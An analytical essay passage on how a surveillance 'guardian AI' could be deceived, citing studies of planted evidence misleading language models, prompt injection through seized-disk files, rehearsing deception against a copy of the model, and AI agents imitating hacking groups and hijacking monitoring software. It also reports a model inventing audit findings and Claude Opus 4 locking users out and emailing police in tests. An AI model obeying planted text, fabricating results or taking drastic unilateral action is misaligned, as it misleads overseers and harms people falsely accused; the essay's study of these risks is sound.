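The people who are hardest to deter are probably not the best deceivers. A lone fanatic cannot run a network of double agents or build a dummy army, and the leaders of a state that can do these things have a lot to lose. The most dangerous adversary would be a small group with both the determination and the skill, and AI may make the skill easier to acquire.

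### How AI models judge planted evidence

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether invented evidence could mislead seven language models. The models rated their belief in 4,800 false claims, based on real news articles, from 1 to 5 and mostly rejected the claims. The researchers then added invented supporting evidence, which an AI model had drafted, criticised and rewritten. Belief in the false claims rose by 93 per cent on average. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the average rating of the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

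The models also replaced a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one, such as acting immediately, in 29 per cent of cases. A guardian that did this might harm someone before anyone had checked the evidence.

People might not have done much better, since experts judged 89.5 per cent of the invented evidence credible. The models also had only the text, like an observer with a single channel that an adversary controls. A guardian would have other channels and would presumably use a stronger model than any in this test.

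Wan and colleagues found a partial remedy. A separate model inferred what the writer of the evidence might be trying to achieve and warned the model judging the claim, which consistently reduced the effect of the false evidence. A guardian could reason about deception in this way, but it would need to avoid the CIA's mistake after Golitsyn's warnings, when the agency came to distrust genuine evidence.

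Planted text can mislead an AI as it would a human reader, but the AI may also follow instructions in the text. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) examines AI assistants that help investigators search seized computers. These assistants may treat text in a file as an instruction rather than as evidence. In the tests, plain text on a disk was enough to make them mislabel photographs they could not see. Giving the assistants access to the photographs defeated this attack for one of the two models.

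The tests used models that run on an investigator's own computer, so they do not show how often such attacks would work against the best systems. They still cast doubt on human review as a safeguard. Investigators use an assistant because they have too many files to read, so the planted text may be in a file that only the assistant has read.

An AI may also fail to read everything in its collection. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that had to find planted absurdities in more documents than it could process. The model invented plausible absurdities of its own instead of saying that the task was too large. A guardian with this fault would accuse people based on records it had not read. Its builders could probably reduce the fault by dividing the reading among many models.

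Some evidence also suggests that a model judges better with more sources. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a January 2022 cyberattack on the Ukrainian government. Investigators had attributed it to one unit of Russian military intelligence, but some technical traces resembled another unit's work. ChatGPT pointed more strongly to the established culprit when the researchers gave it additional intelligence. The researchers already knew the answer, which makes this test easier than identifying an unknown attacker.

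### What a guardian could do better

A guardian would have advantages over the analysts who missed India's tests. It could examine each recording as it arrived, so a decisive picture would not sit unexamined until an analyst came to work. It could choose at random where to look more closely. It could also compare far more channels with one another, such as all 4,950 pairs among a hundred channels.

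Universal tags would also record things that no satellite can. Biopreparat kept its secret partly because outsiders saw only buildings that could have been vaccine plants. Microphones at every laboratory bench would have recorded the staff discussing their work. To hide the program from the microphones, tens of thousands of people would have had to keep up the pretence all day.

Each advantage has a limit. If 1% of channel pairs disagree because of a wrong clock or a misspelled name, comparing 4,950 pairs will produce about 50 contradictions even when nobody is lying. A camera also cannot show whether a culture in a flask is dangerous, and a person working alone need not say anything aloud. More cameras would not solve this, and, as Geist argues, an observer cannot identify false data just by collecting more data.

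The system would be weakest against governments. In Bostrom's proposal each state monitors its own citizens, so a state with a secret weapons programme would control the recordings from its laboratories. It could edit or invent them, much as MI5 wrote the reports of Germany's spies. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance cannot deal with dangerous states, and argues that the world would also need a global authority that could carry out intrusive inspections.

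### Rehearsing against a copy

An adversary with a copy of the guardian could practise deceiving it. Suppose one staged story in a hundred would succeed. Without a copy, the adversary would probably fail at the first attempt and might be arrested. A copy would let the adversary try 500 stories in private. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one will work is 99 per cent (1 − 0.99^500).

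The experiment by Wan and colleagues gives some evidence about rehearsal, although they did not design it to test this. They used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to write, criticise and improve false evidence. That evidence also persuaded GPT-5 and models from other companies, so an adversary may not need an exact copy of the guardian to practise on. Further rounds of practice added less, raising GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest claims from 3.57 after the first round to 3.91 after the third.

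The best defence of the guardian is that an adversary can have a copy of its program without knowing all the evidence it receives. A staged delivery might pass the program's checks but contradict a neighbour's recording that the adversary didn't know about. The guardian's builders could therefore publish the program and keep the recordings secret. This protects the guardian much less if it has only one source of evidence, or if the adversary controls every source.

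Frequent changes to the program would also make rehearsal less useful. Goertzel's AI would be poorly suited to them, because it would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence. Over 200 years, adversaries would have plenty of time to study it.

A single guardian would also repeat its mistakes everywhere. If a trick has a 20 per cent chance of fooling any one reviewer, it would fool all ten members of an independent panel about once in ten million attempts, but it would fool ten copies of one program 20 per cent of the time. Human officials, by contrast, disagree with one another, as they did over Cuba in 1962.

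Several guardians from different developers might restore some of that disagreement, but results from Wan and colleagues suggest they would restore less than one might hope, since the same false evidence persuaded models from several companies. Giving the guardians different sensors would probably help more than giving them different programs.

### False alarms among eight billion people

Even if nobody tried to deceive it, a guardian AI looking for rare plotters would mostly flag innocent people. If Bostrom's figure of one in a million were exact, there would be 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. If the guardian flagged 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. A flagged person would then have only about one chance in a thousand of being a plotter.

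The guardian can improve on this by checking again. Suppose each further check clears 99 per cent of the innocent people who remain under suspicion and keeps 90 per cent of the plotters:

| Stage | Plotters under suspicion | Innocent people under suspicion | Chance that a suspect is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 7,920 | 8,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After a second check | 7,128 | 80,000 | 8% |
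| After a third check | 6,415 | 800 | 89% |

Repeated checks are a good answer to the claim that false alarms would make a guardian useless. But after these checks the guardian has still missed 1,585 of the 8,000 plotters, and in Bostrom's scenario each of them could destroy a city. The checks must also be independent, because a second check that relies on the same staged recording as the first will probably repeat its result.

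The figure of 8,000 may be far too high for this purpose. Bostrom's estimate is of people who would cause mass destruction if it were easy, and most of them would not be preparing an attack in a given week. If one in a hundred were, there would be 80 plotters, and the first stage would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

An adversary could deliberately cause false alarms, as Russia does when it sends unarmed drones among armed ones. For example, supporters of a plot could all buy suspicious but harmless equipment.

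### Evidence staged against the innocent

Someone might also fake evidence of a threat to make the guardian act against an innocent person or country. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That means acting on roughly a 1 per cent chance of guilt, which would help anyone trying to use the guardian against an enemy, because the fake evidence would not need to be very convincing.

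Suppose there are 8,000 real plotters, and people frame another 8,000 innocents so well that the evidence looks identical. However intelligent the guardian is, it cannot put the chance of guilt above 50 per cent for any of the 16,000 without further evidence. It will jail them all if it acts on a 1 per cent chance, and none of them, including the real plotters, if it waits until it is 90 per cent sure.

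If the signs used to identify an attacker are public, someone who wants to frame that attacker can learn what evidence to plant. Security analysts identify hacking groups partly by their habits, which are listed in a public catalogue. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the published profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had them attack practice networks. All ten attacks on an ordinary business network succeeded, and 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used in them appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating.

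The researchers conclude that an investigator could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. The match is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because hacking groups share many techniques and investigators can also use informants and intercepted messages. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops such agents. All ten attacks on a military practice network failed or ended in stalemate, so imitating a group's habits did not guarantee a successful attack.

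In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control the network. An adversary might take over a guardian's sensors in the same way and could then supply false evidence without staging anything in front of a camera.

Some AI models have already acted on accusations in tests. Testers placed Claude Opus 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it control of a computer and told it to take the initiative. It often took bold action, such as locking the users out or emailing the press and the police. In a warning quoted by the technology site BGR in 2025, Anthropic said this could go wrong if people gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

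*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should still be able to report wrongdoing, but only within a system that verifies reports and protects against false ones. Neither Bostrom's nor Goertzel's proposal fully provides such a system. Goertzel's AI would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. But a majority that had seen the same staged evidence as the AI might approve. Bostrom's panel of 100 citizens would have the same problem.

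Universal surveillance would give innocent people some protection against being framed, because their tags would have recorded where they had been and whoever planted the evidence would have been wearing a tag too. This would work well against a neighbour who hid chemicals in someone's garage, but badly against forged computer records, which can be planted remotely, and against officials who controlled the recordings.

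A guardian could also limit the harm by starting with reversible steps, such as asking questions or sending an inspector. It could take harsher measures only after confirming the threat through a source the accuser could not have influenced. But confirmation takes time, and Bostrom warns that governments might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. If the guardian's public rules allowed it to skip confirmation in an emergency, someone trying to frame another party would have a reason to stage one.
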